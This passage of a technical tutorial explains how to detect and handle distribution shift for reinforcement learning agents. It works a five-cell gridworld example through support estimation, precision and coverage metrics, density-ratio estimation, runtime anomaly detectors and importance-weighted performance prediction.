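| 9,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

The annex test never gets above 0.93, because one visit in fifteen is to the Annex. The middle column also seems to level off well below 1, and only at very large $\lambda$ is it clear that it keeps rising. With real data, the evaluator would have to estimate the Tunnel's tiny training probability from a log that may contain no visits to it.

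### Drawing a boundary around the training data

Some tools estimate the support directly. The simplest places a ball of fixed radius around every training point and counts any state inside a ball as familiar. *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (2010) traces the analysis of this method to Devroye and Wise in 1980. The method never accepts a state farther from the true support than the radius. In *Local Support Learning*, Ben-Kish, Kumar and colleagues (2026) note that the evaluator has to store every training point, and that the method rejects states that fall in gaps between the balls, even when those states are inside the support. When states have many dimensions, filling the gaps takes either an enormous number of points or a radius so large that the boundary becomes loose.

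A *one-class support vector machine* (one-class SVM) learns a boundary around most of the training data and stores only the points on or outside it. The kernel width determines how closely the boundary follows the data, and a second setting, $\nu$, limits the share of training points that may fall outside. *Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation* (2015) explains that setting $\nu=1-\alpha$ is a way to estimate the smallest region that holds at least a share $\alpha$ of the probability.

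That region is smaller than the support whenever $\nu$ is above zero. In the five-cell grid, the Tunnel accounts for 3.3% of training visits, and the smallest set of cells that holds 95% of the visits is Start, Bridge and Goal. An evaluator who aimed for 95% would therefore count the Tunnel as outside the support. The closed-bridge test would then look like a support shift, with 30% of its visits outside the support.

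Fang and colleagues use a one-class SVM to split a small set of test examples into those inside and those outside the training support, so they can treat the two groups differently when retraining a classifier. They call splitting the examples accurately the most challenging part of their method.

### Precision and coverage

Researchers who build image generators have a related problem. They want to know whether generated images look like real ones, and whether they include the full variety of real ones. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) answers with balls whose size adapts to the data. Each ball reaches from a point to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the same sample, so the balls are small where data are dense and large where they are sparse. The paper uses these balls to define a measure called precision. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable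 Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, argue that precision is unreliable and propose other measures, including one called coverage. With training data in place of real images and test data in place of generated ones, the definitions are:

- *precision* is the share of test points that fall inside at least one ball around a training point;
- *coverage* is the share of training points whose ball contains at least one test point.

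Suppose a robot moves along a corridor, and the training log has ten positions, at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 metres. With $k=1$, every ball has a radius of 1 metre, and together the balls extend from 0 to 11 metres. Now take two tests, each with ten positions:

- In the crowded test, the robot is at 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 2.7 and 9.5 metres.
- In the overshooting test, it is at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 6.5, 7.5, 8.5, 9.5, 14 and 14.5 metres.

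All ten crowded positions fall inside a ball, so precision is 1. But no test position lies within a metre of the training points at 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, so coverage is 0.5. In the overshooting test, the positions at 14 and 14.5 are outside every ball, so precision is 0.8. Every training point has a test position nearby, so coverage is 1.

| Setting | Crowded: precision | Crowded: coverage | Overshooting: precision | Overshooting: coverage |
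|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| $k=5$ | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| $k=1$, plus a stray training point at 20 m | 1.0 | 0.45 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The lower rows show that changing $k$ or adding one outlier can change the result. With $k=5$, the ball around the training point at 10 metres extends to 15 metres and includes both new positions. A single stray training point at 20 metres has the same effect, because its nearest neighbour is 10 metres away, which makes its ball large. Naeem and colleagues criticise precision for this sensitivity to outliers and propose replacing it with a measure that counts how many balls contain each test point. In the example, the positions at 14 and 14.5 metres would each be in one ball, and the other eight would each be in two.

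Large samples make precision more trustworthy. In *Trust the Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) use these measures to flag harmful prompts to language models. They prove, under mild assumptions about the distributions, that if a share $\alpha$ of the test distribution lies outside the support of the reference data, precision tends to $1-\alpha$ as the reference data grow. However, Sykes and colleagues point out that two very different distributions can score perfectly if they have the same support, so a precision of 1 does not mean that nothing has changed.

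Expected coverage is below 1 even without any shift, because some training points will have no test point nearby by chance. Naeem and colleagues calculate that for large samples of equal size, expected coverage is $1-1/2^k$, or 0.969 for $k=5$. By the same reasoning, where the density ratio (test divided by training) is $r$, a training point has a probability of about $1/(1+r)^k$ of being uncovered. For $k=5$, that is 62% at a ratio of 0.1, 3% at a ratio of 1, and 0.4% at a ratio of 2.

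Coverage therefore responds mainly to familiar states that have become rarer. If 20% of the test states move outside the support and the rest keep their proportions, precision falls by 20 percentage points and coverage by only about 2. Other changes may not affect coverage at all. In an experiment in *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023), coverage stayed at 1 as generated samples became steadily more diverse, then dropped to 0 when the samples left the balls around the real data.

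An evaluator should first run the agent on fresh draws from the training levels to measure precision and coverage when nothing has shifted. If precision in the new environment falls well below that baseline, some test states are farther from the training data than chance would explain. If only coverage falls, the likely cause is a density shift.

### Density ratios when the overlap is thin

A classifier that separates training states from test states can also estimate the density ratio at each state. If the samples are equal in size and $c(x)$ is the ideal classifier's probability that state $x$ came from the test, then

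$$\frac{P_{\text{test}}(x)}{P_{\text{train}}(x)}=\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}$$

In the closed-bridge test, nine out of every ten Tunnel visits in the mixture come from the test, so the classifier's probability there is 0.9, which gives the correct ratio of 9. Every Annex visit comes from the test, so the probability there is 1 and the formula divides by zero. An infinite or very large ratio isn't a reliable sign of support shift, because a state that training could produce but happened not to would give the same result.

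Choi, Liao and Ermon (2021), in *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation*, show how this goes wrong with two normal distributions in the plane, one centred at (0,0) and the other at (3,3), both with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A normal distribution has positive density everywhere, so the two have exactly the same support. In a scatter plot they look like separate clouds. If the cloud at (0,0) is the training data, the true density ratio at a point $(x_1,x_2)$ is

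$$e^{\,3x_1+3x_2-9}$$

The ratio of test density to training density is 1 halfway between the centres and about 8,100 at (3,3). Only about one training point in 4,000 falls within one unit of (3,3), compared with 39% of the test points. A log of a few hundred training points will therefore usually contain no points in that region, and the classifier has to extrapolate. Choi and colleagues found that the classifier's estimates of the ratio were noticeably inaccurate. They present the example as a mismatch in support, although it is strictly a case of thin overlap.

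An even simpler case explains the failure. Two normal distributions on a line are centred at $m$ and $-m$, and the logarithm of their ratio is exactly $2mx$, so a logistic regression has to learn the slope $2m$. If every point from one sample is positive and every point from the other is negative, a steeper slope always fits the labels better, and the fitted slope grows without bound. Only points on the opposite side of zero from their own distribution's mean can prevent this, and at $m=5$ they make up about one point in 3.5 million. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with $m^2$.

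*Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) calls such a gap a "density-chasm" and reports that in its experiments, exponentially more data brought only a linear improvement. It suggests, as a rule of thumb, that classifiers estimate ratios well when the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is below about 20 nats. The divergence between the clouds at (0,0) and (3,3) is only 9 nats, so a divergence below 20 nats does not guarantee a good estimate.

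More elaborate density-ratio estimators can make it harder to detect states outside the training support. *Dequantified Diffusion-Schrödinger Bridge for Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) addresses the "support-chasm", where the region common to both supports is smaller than some threshold. It adds noise to a series of distributions that lead from one dataset to the other, which widens their support and makes the estimates more stable. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (Antipov, Palma and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the two distributions have the same support. A finite ratio from either method is therefore not evidence that the supports overlap.

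The *relative density ratio* avoids infinite values by comparing the test distribution with an equal mixture of test and training:

$$r(x)=\frac{P_{\text{test}}(x)}{\tfrac12 P_{\text{test}}(x)+\tfrac12 P_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, introduced a general version of the relative ratio, in which the test distribution has a share $\alpha$ of the mixture and the ratio cannot exceed $1/\alpha$. They note that the ordinary ratio has no upper limit even in mild cases, such as two normal distributions whose centres are half a standard deviation apart. Xu and colleagues recommend the equal mixture, which gives a relative ratio between 0 and 2. The ratio is 0 where the test distribution has no probability, 1 where the two distributions agree, and 2 exactly where the test distribution has positive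 probability and the training distribution has none. It equals $2c(x)$, twice the ideal classifier's probability.

For the closed-bridge test, the relative ratio is 0.2 on the Bridge, 1 at Start, 1.8 in the Tunnel and 2 in the Annex. These values separate the two shifts clearly. But if training closes the Bridge in only one level in ten thousand, the Tunnel's ratio rises to 1.9998, which no estimate from a realistic sample could distinguish from 2. The bound makes the ratio stable partly by compressing all the difficult cases into a narrow range just below 2. Even with the bound, Xu and colleagues found estimation errors when they trained a small neural network on 1,000 draws from each of two normal distributions. They suspect the errors are partly caused by how such networks extrapolate into regions with little data.

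Evaluators can report an extreme ratio more honestly by using the limit of $3/n$ to give a lower bound. Suppose a situation occurs in 10% of test episodes and in none of 3,000 independent training episodes. Its training probability is then at most 0.1% at 95% confidence, so the density ratio is at least 100 and the relative ratio at least 1.98. These bounds hold whether the true ratio is 100, a million or undefined. Chen and colleagues list a similar remedy for gaps in support, which is to restrict the comparison to the region that both distributions cover and report only bounds for the rest.

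### Errors that training data cannot reveal

All these tools depend on how the evaluator measures distance between states. Two pictures that differ only by a shift of one pixel can be far apart if the evaluator compares them pixel by pixel. Researchers therefore usually compare features from a neural network, but Naeem and colleagues found that features learned from ordinary photographs behaved unexpectedly on very different data. For handwritten digits and spectrograms, a network with random weights gave more sensible results. An agent's camera view of a simulated grid may also be very different from ordinary photographs. A result such as "4% of test states are outside the support" is incomplete without the features, the radius or $k$, and the threshold.

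Choosing these settings by checking the estimator on held-out training data can detect only one kind of error. Ben-Kish and colleagues met this problem while trying to stop language models from forgetting old skills when they learn new ones. Their method gives each part of the network a gate, which should apply the new learning only to inputs that resemble the new training data. In an appendix, they divide a gate's errors into the *deficit*, the part of the support that it wrongly rejects, and the *excess*, the region outside the support that it wrongly accepts. Training data reveal the deficit but contain nothing from the excess, so the size of the excess doesn't affect any score averaged over them.

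Three one-dimensional examples in the appendix show how large it can be:

- Half of the training data lie between −3 and −2 and half between 2 and 3. If the evaluator fits a single normal distribution, any threshold that accepts both groups also accepts the gap between them, and more data do not help.
- The training data lie between 0 and 1, and two candidate models fit them equally well. One of them also accepts everything between 7 and 8, and the data give no reason to prefer the other.
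- A classifier learns to separate training data between 0 and 1 from comparison data between 2 and 3. A cut-off anywhere between 1 and 2 makes no errors, but everything from −10 to 0 is then accepted too.

A classifier trained to separate the agent's training states from the states in one particular test may work perfectly on that test and still be wrong about states in the next one.

Something other than the training data has to limit the excess. A ball's radius limits it, but this method has to store all the points. A classifier can instead be trained to reject points scattered evenly over the whole space, but in many dimensions it needs a huge number of them because hardly any land near the support. A density model can also work if its form suits the data. Ben-Kish and colleagues prove that its excess shrinks as the density estimate improves, but they assume that every input has either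 zero density or at least some minimum density. That assumption rules out thin overlap, which is the hardest case for an evaluator. In their experiments, gates based on density models still opened for about 16% of the pieces of text that came from outside the new training data. Smoothing the decisions over time reduced this to 5%.

An evaluator with a simulator can measure part of the excess by building states that are provably unreachable under the rules and counting how many the estimator accepts. In the five-cell grid, the evaluator would place the agent in the Annex. If the estimator accepts the Annex, its acceptance of any other state is weak evidence that the state lies in the training support. If it rejects the Annex, that shows only that it can reject the Annex and perhaps similar states, so a detector meant to run during episodes needs to be tested on a wider range of unreachable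 states.

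## Detecting a shift while the agent is running

A detector that runs alongside the agent has only the current episode up to the present step, whereas an evaluator comparing two collected datasets can use all the data. The detector usually gives each step an anomaly score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Developers set the threshold using clean episodes from the training environment.

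### How much one episode can reveal

In the annex test, the support shift can be detected as soon as an episode begins in the Annex, provided someone has already shown that training could not produce that state. Detecting the shift in the closed-bridge test takes several episodes, because the Bridge was also closed in one training episode in ten.

*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to accumulate evidence, Wald's sequential probability ratio test. After each observation, the test updates the ratio of the data's probability under the new conditions to its probability under the old ones, and it stops when the ratio crosses an upper or lower limit. A closed Bridge multiplies the ratio by nine, and an open one divides it by nine. For error rates of about 1%, the upper limit is 99, which the ratio passes once closed Bridges outnumber open ones by three. In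 the closed-bridge test, a decision takes 3.7 episodes on average.

Wald's test requires both distributions in advance, and a detector rarely has the second. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, can work without it:

$$g_t=\max(0,\;g_{t-1}+e_t-\nu-k)$$

Here $e_t$ is the latest anomaly score, $\nu$ is the average score in clean episodes, and $k$ is a small allowance. Many slightly raised scores can together push $g_t$ over the threshold, even if none of them would alone.

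### Competing definitions of "out of distribution"

These detectors are meant to detect situations that are "out of distribution", but researchers disagree about what the term covers. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, try to identify situations that the agent has "not encountered" in training, which is close to support shift. *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) also counts states as out of distribution if the agent visited them early in training but no longer visits them often, because the network may have forgotten them.

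*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) counts a transition as out-of-distribution if its probability differs from its probability in training, which includes density shifts in the dynamics. It adds a second category for states that the agent encountered too rarely. The table applies three definitions to the five-cell grid, assuming that the agent had enough practice in the Tunnel.

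| Definition | Bridge closed more often | Start in the Annex | Moves fail more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation not encountered in training | no | yes | no |
| Transition has a new probability, or state was too rare in training | no | yes | yes |
| Any difference between training and test conditions | yes | yes | yes |

The second row has a "no" for the Bridge because more frequent closures change how episodes begin, but not what a move does in a given state. The third row follows the usage of Wibowo and colleagues, who note that the label does not identify which component changed.

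Definitions can also vary within a paper. The formal definitions in Nasvytis and colleagues cover any perturbation of the observations or the dynamics, whether or not it produces anything new. Prashant and colleagues base their detection rule on how far the next state is from the expected one, so that it also flags highly unpredictable transitions. If a move failed half the time in training and still does in testing, their rule could flag it even though nothing has changed.

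### How three kinds of detector compute their scores

A *state-density detector* estimates how common each state is in clean episodes and uses the negative logarithm of that estimate as the score. For continuous states, kernel density estimation (KDE) places a small bump on every recorded state and adds up the heights of the bumps at the new state. In the grid, Start scores 1.1, the Bridge 1.2 and the Tunnel 3.4. The Annex would score infinity, so software adds a tiny constant to the estimate to keep the score finite.

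With a threshold of 3, every visit to the Tunnel raises an alarm. A one-class SVM set to accept about 95% of training visits would similarly reject the Tunnel. This method can therefore detect a density shift towards rare states. It would miss a shift towards common states, such as the Bridge always being open, because every score would be low.

It can also miss a density shift in the dynamics. Suppose each move fails 10% of the time in training and 50% of the time in the test, leaving the agent where it was. Being stuck at Start for five steps is an unusual sequence, but the agent gets five scores of about 1.1, among the lowest in the grid, because Start itself is one of the most familiar states.

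A *dynamics-model detector* scores the sequence one step at a time. Developers train a network on clean episodes to predict the next state from the current state and action, and the detector compares each prediction with what happened. The score can be the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. In the example, a successful move scores 0.1 and a failed one 2.3, so the average score rises from 0.3 in training to 1.2 in the test.

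The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM) uses a different score. It trains several networks, samples several possible next states $\hat s_{t+1}^{(m,k)}$ from each, and keeps the smallest error:

$$z_t=\min_{m,k}\left\|s_{t+1}-\hat s_{t+1}^{(m,k)}\right\|^2$$

This works for detecting transitions that training could not produce, but it can miss familiar ones that have become more frequent. If the model had learned the 10% failure rate exactly, a hundred samples would almost always include a failed move, and a real failure would then score zero no matter how often failures occurred.

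Any detector of this type can also miss a shift when the agent enters unfamiliar states but each step is still predictable. It would not detect the shift in the closed-bridge test either, because every transition in that test is ordinary.

Prashant and colleagues built a variant from five networks that reconstruct the next state given the current one. It raises an alarm if all five reconstruction errors exceed a threshold taken from training data. They tested it in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, by altering gravity, wind or turbulence, or by perturbing the agent's actions. They measured performance by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their detector's AUROC was 0.76, against 0.65 for PEDM.

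They also claim that their threshold guarantees a chosen detection rate, but calibration on training data can control only the rate of false alarms.

A *time-series detector* scores a stretch of recent states. DEXTER, from Nasvytis and colleagues, works as follows:

1. It takes the last ten states.
2. For each coordinate of the state, it computes hundreds of statistics, such as the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values.
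3. It passes them to an *isolation forest*, which splits clean data at random many times and gives a high score to any point that few splits are enough to separate.
4. It averages the scores of all coordinates.

Five steps stuck at Start would appear as an unusually flat stretch. DEXTER can give high scores to both rare and impossible stretches, so a high score alone doesn't tell them apart. It also handles each coordinate separately and ignores the actions, so it can miss a change in how the coordinates and actions relate to one another.

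### Noise that changes only in its timing

Nasvytis and colleagues designed DEXTER because earlier benchmarks used disturbances with no structure over time, such as independent noise. A smudge on a camera lens, by contrast, produces a run of similar errors. They trained agents with independent noise and then, at a random moment in each test episode, made the noise correlated over time without changing its magnitude.

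If the noise is Gaussian, independent noise could produce any sequence that correlated noise can, though perhaps with a tiny probability. The change in the noise is therefore a density shift, even though the paper states its aim in terms of situations not encountered.

A change from independent to correlated noise shows up in averages of the noise values, but not in single values. When the noise is independent, the average of ten values has a standard deviation 0.32 times that of a single value. When successive values have a correlation of 0.95, the ratio rises to 0.92 because the errors cancel out less.

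When the noise affected only the observations, PEDM's average AUROC was 0.59 across three control tasks. DEXTER had the best score in 17 of the 18 settings. With medium noise in a pole-balancing task, a CUSUM version of DEXTER raised an alarm after 13 steps, compared with 133 for a CUSUM version of PEDM. The threshold for DEXTER's version was set to produce false alarms in 1% of clean episodes.

PEDM did better than DEXTER against severe disturbances that lacked this time structure. When strong noise disrupted the actions in the pole-balancing task, PEDM scored 0.98 and DEXTER scored 0.55. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two.

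They report the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, so their scores warrant some caution. A detector that consistently gave anomalies lower scores would look successful, although an alarm that responds only to high scores would miss those anomalies.

Aljaafari and colleagues later replaced DEXTER's hundreds of statistics with two: the average of the window, and how similar its last value is to the others. In their correlated-noise tests, this simpler detector equalled or beat DEXTER in 17 of 24 settings. Training took about two seconds instead of twenty minutes.

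### Nine faults in a lunar lander

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in LunarLander. The state consists of eight numbers: the craft's position and velocity (two each), its tilt, its rotation speed and whether each leg is touching the ground. The same trained agent flew every episode. They fitted the detectors to 30 clean episodes and tested them on 20 episodes for each fault. The fault began at step 166, and episodes lasted at most 500 steps.

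They compared each faulty step with the same step of a clean episode that had the same random seed. Many earlier studies, including DEXTER's, compared later steps with earlier ones in the same episode, which can favour a detector whose score rises over time regardless of any fault. One detector, which measured how fast neighbouring trajectories diverge, had an AUROC of 0.81 at telling late steps from early ones in clean episodes, where there was no fault to detect. With the matched comparison, its average AUROC over the nine faults was only 0.54.

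Mittag and colleagues group the faults by the part of the system they disturb, but all nine involve a support shift in the recorded transitions, for the reasons in the second column. The other columns give results for the detector with the highest AUROC on each fault. "False alarms" is the share of clean steps that would trigger an alarm if the threshold were low enough to catch 95% of faulty steps. The delay uses each detector's own threshold, and a delay of 334 steps means the detector never raised an alarm.

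| Fault | What training could not produce | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy readings | Leg-contact values other than 0 and 1 | Time-series | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Readings drop out | Sudden falls to zero and back | Time-series | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Sudden jumps | Time-series | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| Readings offset and stretched | Speeds that disagree with movement | KDE | 0.997 | 1% | 0 |
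| Delayed readings | Movement that doesn't match the logged action | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Engine control sticks | Movement that doesn't match the logged action | KDE | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Larger movements | More than double the usual change per step | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Larger movements with main engine only | Excess change when that engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |
| Gradually larger movements | Excess change that grows over 200 steps | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |

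None of the nine faults is a pure density shift in transitions, so high scores here are not evidence that a detector would notice one. Delayed readings come closest, because every reading is a real state from the same flight and only the action logged with it is wrong.

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew tested this fault again with ten trained agents in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Detectors that scored each state on its own had AUROCs of about 0.50. A model that predicted the next state without using the action reached 0.52, while PEDM, which uses the action, reached 0.73.

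A detector with a high AUROC can still be slow to raise an alarm. In the original benchmark, PEDM had the best average AUROC, 0.874, but also the longest average delay, 272 steps. The time-series detector had an average AUROC of 0.839 and a delay of 49 steps. PEDM's threshold was the highest score in a set of clean data, and many faulty steps scored above their clean counterparts but did not reach that threshold.

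In the follow-up study, Mittag and colleagues chose thresholds that about 5% of clean steps exceeded. With these thresholds, PEDM's detection delay averaged 12.5 steps across six environments and the four faults they could apply in all six. But a 5% rate means about 25 false alarms in a clean episode of 500 steps. An evaluator who plans to stop the agent at the first alarm should therefore set the threshold based on the share of clean episodes that trigger an alarm.

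Averaging recent scores is another way to reduce errors. The follow-up's main detector compares how well two models, one predicting forwards and one backwards, account for each transition. At medium severity, averaging its score over 20 steps raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but lengthened the delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. The backward model did not measurably help, so Mittag and colleagues recommend using only the forward model.

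### What an alarm does not establish

The first five faults in the table were added to the recording after the flight. The agent never received the altered readings, so they cannot have changed its actions or its return. A near-perfect AUROC on noisy readings is therefore no evidence that the noise would make the agent crash.

An agent can encounter an unfamiliar state without failing. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that standard training gives no guarantee about errors on inputs unlike those in the training data, but some agents in the coloured-cross experiment still succeeded with the new colour.

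An agent can also fail in a state it has visited often because it learned a poor action there, and the detector would treat that failure as normal. Performance can fall even when the states and actions don't change. When Mittag and colleagues changed only the rewards, the scores of all their main detectors stayed exactly the same, because none of them used the reward as an input.

An alarm also does not identify the cause of a shift. KDE was the best detector of the sticking engine control because the fault soon put the craft into unusual states, but KDE had no information about the engines.

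## Predicting performance by reweighting training data

After a density shift, an evaluator can use old training episodes to predict how well the agent will do in the new conditions. The evaluator gives more weight to episodes that are more common in the test and less weight to the others, then adds up the weighted results. This method, *importance weighting*, fails when the test contains cases that training could not produce.

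### The identity and its conditions

Suppose the agent in the five-cell grid hesitates in the Tunnel and wastes three moves there on average. Its return is 0.8 when the Bridge is open and 0.5 when it is closed, so it averages 0.77 in training. For the closed-bridge test, the evaluator gives each open level a weight of 1/9 and each closed level a weight of 9:

$$0.9\times\tfrac19\times0.8\;+\;0.1\times9\times0.5\;=\;0.53$$

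This equals the true test average, 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5, and the evaluator did not have to run the test. In general, if $g(x)$ is the agent's average return in case $x$, then

$$\sum_x P_{\text{test}}(x)\,g(x)=\sum_x P_{\text{train}}(x)\,\frac{P_{\text{test}}(x)}{P_{\text{train}}(x)}\,g(x)$$

The right-hand side averages over the training data, weighting each case by its density ratio. The step from left to right divides by $P_{\text{train}}(x)$, so every case that is possible in the test must also be possible in training. Katdare, Liu and Driggs Campbell (2021) state this condition in *Off Environment Evaluation Using Convex Risk Minimization*, where they use the identity to predict how a fixed policy will perform in a new environment. Cases that occur only in training cause no problem, because their weight is zero.

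The identity also has the same $g(x)$ on both sides, so it assumes that outcomes within supported cases are unchanged. If the evaluator weights by level, then the policy, dynamics and rewards within each level must be the same in the test as in training. An orange lens that confused the agent would lower its score, but the prediction would still be 0.53 because the weights depend only on the Bridge.

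In the annex test, the evaluator has training data for 80% of the episodes, which gives a weighted sum of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.61. The other 20% start in the Annex and add nothing to the sum, as if the agent scored zero in them. If the agent leaves the Annex and hesitates in the Tunnel as usual, it scores 0.5 in those episodes and the true average is 0.71. If it stays in the Annex until the episode ends after 20 moves, it scores −2 and the true average is 0.21.

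Weights should average 1 over the training data, so the average of 0.8 here is a warning sign. It equals the share of the test that training covers. Evaluators often hide this warning by dividing the result by the average weight, a step called self-normalisation. That would give 0.76, the agent's average in the supported episodes alone. Some methods for estimating density ratios also hide it by forcing the weights to average 1.

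### The same weights, two different outcomes

Fang and colleagues prove two theorems about importance weighting for classifiers. They assume that the loss, a penalty for poor predictions, is always above zero.

- If the training support equals or contains the test support, the weighted training loss equals the test loss for every classifier.
- If some of the test support lies outside the training support, the weighted training loss is smaller than the test loss for every classifier.

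The proof splits the test loss into a part from inside the training support and a part from outside it. The weighted training loss equals the inside part, and the outside part is positive, so leaving it out always underestimates the classifier's test loss. For returns, the direction of the error depends on the signs of the rewards. If rewards are never negative, leaving out the unsupported episodes makes the predicted total too low or leaves it unchanged. In the grid, where moves reduce the return, the prediction can be too high or too low.

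An example from the same paper shows how much can depend on the part missing from the training data. Red and blue points lie in a two-by-two grid of squares. The training data come only from the two left squares, with red at the top and blue at the bottom, while the test covers all four squares equally. In one version, the right squares have the same colours as the left ones. In the other, their colours are reversed, which makes a checkerboard.

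The training data and the weights are identical in both versions. The test density on each left-hand square is half the training density, so every training point gets a weight of ½. Halving every loss doesn't change which classifier has the lowest loss. A classifier that learns the simplest rule, red above and blue below, is right every time in the first version but only half the time in the second. Fang and colleagues confirmed this difference with 200 training points.

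Their remedy uses some labelled test data and adds two terms. The first is the weighted training loss, with weights calculated only from test points inside the training support, multiplied by the share of the test data inside that support. The second is the average loss on test points outside the support, multiplied by their share. With one test point from each square, this method learned the checkerboard. It succeeded because it had data from the region missing from training, which an evaluator of the Annex would also need.

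### Weighting whole episodes

For an agent, a case can be a whole episode $\tau$. Its weight $w(\tau)$ is then the trajectory ratio, a product of one-step ratios.

Chen and colleagues organise their survey around three ways in which such ratios can fail. They call them levels of weak support, in a different sense from the levels of an environment:

- *Support non-coverage* is a support shift in the trajectories.
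- *Thin overlap* leaves a ratio with no upper limit. The ratio's average square, or second moment, may be finite or infinite.
- *Trajectory singularity* means that the two distributions have essentially no trajectories in common, or are confined to different lower-dimensional sets.

Singularity can occur even if every individual state in the test could also occur in training. Suppose a robot's position jitters at random in continuous time, with larger jitters in the test than in training. You could work out the size of the jitter from a perfect recording of any stretch of motion, so no test recording could have come from training. This complete separation doesn't arise in a simulator that moves in discrete steps.

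Chen and colleagues warn against mistaking non-coverage for thin overlap, where the variance is large but more data could eventually reduce it. The opposite mistake, treating thin overlap as non-coverage, discards usable information.

### How quickly long episodes use up the data

A few heavily weighted trajectories can dominate the average, which makes it unreliable. The *effective sample size* measures this loss. For $n$ trajectories with weights that average 1, it is approximately

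$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w^2]}$$

In the closed-bridge test, the second moment of the level weights is 8.1, so 10,000 training episodes are worth about 1,230 equally weighted ones.

For trajectories, Chen and colleagues show that the second moment grows exponentially with length. If the one-step ratios $r_t$ are independent and have the same distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w^2]=\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[r_1^2]\right)^H$$

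where $H$ is the number of steps. Suppose moves fail 10% of the time in training and 13% in the test. The one-step second moment is 1.01, which looks harmless. A failure rate of 19.5% in the test would raise it to 1.1. The table starts with 10,000 training trajectories. Its last column concerns a separate problem, a transition that is impossible in training but has a 1% chance of occurring at each step of the test.

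| Steps | Effective trajectories, second moment 1.01 | Effective trajectories, second moment 1.1 | Test episodes with a new transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,053 | 3,855 | 10% |
| 50 | 6,080 | 85 | 40% |
| 100 | 3,697 | 0.7 | 63% |
| 500 | 69 | practically 0 | 99.3% |

This can happen even when the new conditions are no harder. In a gridworld used by Katdare and colleagues, the agent moves in its chosen direction 70% of the time in training and 90% in the test. If slips are otherwise distributed in the same way, the one-step second moment is 1.19. The effective sample size of 10,000 trajectories is then about 306 after 20 steps and less than two after 50. A simulator can produce many more trajectories, but at 100 steps the second moment is about 37 million, so it would take about that many trajectories to get an effective sample size of one.

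An evaluator can try to reduce the variance by weighting each reward only by the ratios for the steps that came before it. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, found that this doesn't always work in episodes of limited length. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the mean squared error can still grow as fast as $2^H$, and that self-normalised weights can need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories to reduce the error by a constant factor.

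The effective sample size can also be misleading, because evaluators usually estimate it from the weights in their log. Suppose the Bridge is closed in one training level in ten thousand and in nine test levels out of ten. A closed level then has a weight of 9,000, and 10,000 training episodes have a true effective sample size of about 1.2. But there is a 37% chance that the log contains no closed levels. Every weight in it would then be about 0.1, and because the weights are equal, the estimated effective sample size would be 10,000. Here too, the average weight reveals the problem, because it is about 0.1 instead of 1.

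### When episodes contain a transition that training ruled out

The last column of the table comes from a simple formula. If each step has a chance $h$ of producing the new transition, then the share of episodes that contain it at least once is

$$1-(1-h)^H$$

When $h$ is 1%, the gap in support affects one step in a hundred, which makes most 100-step episodes and nearly all 500-step episodes unsupported. Adding training episodes can't reduce these proportions.

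If nothing else is new, the evaluator can still estimate how the agent does in the 37% of 100-step episodes that avoid the new transition. Chen and colleagues claim in their Observation 1 that the training and test distributions are mutually singular, which would make this estimate impossible. But their proof shows only that the test distribution is not *absolutely continuous* with respect to training, because some trajectories have positive probability in the test and zero in training. Mutual singularity requires a set of trajectories with probability one in the test and zero in training, and a new transition produces such a set only if it is certain to occur in the test. Observation 1 becomes a better approximation as episodes get longer and fewer of them avoid the transition.

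### Weighting levels instead of trajectories

If only the mix of levels has changed, trajectory ratios are easy to avoid. Once the level is given, every later factor is the same in training and the test and cancels, leaving

$$w(\tau)=\frac{P_{\text{test}}(c)}{P_{\text{train}}(c)}$$

for an episode in level $c$. The evaluator can usually read both probabilities from the settings of the level generator. The effective sample size no longer depends on the length of the episode, so 10,000 training episodes are worth 1,230 for the closed-bridge test whether each lasts two moves or two thousand.

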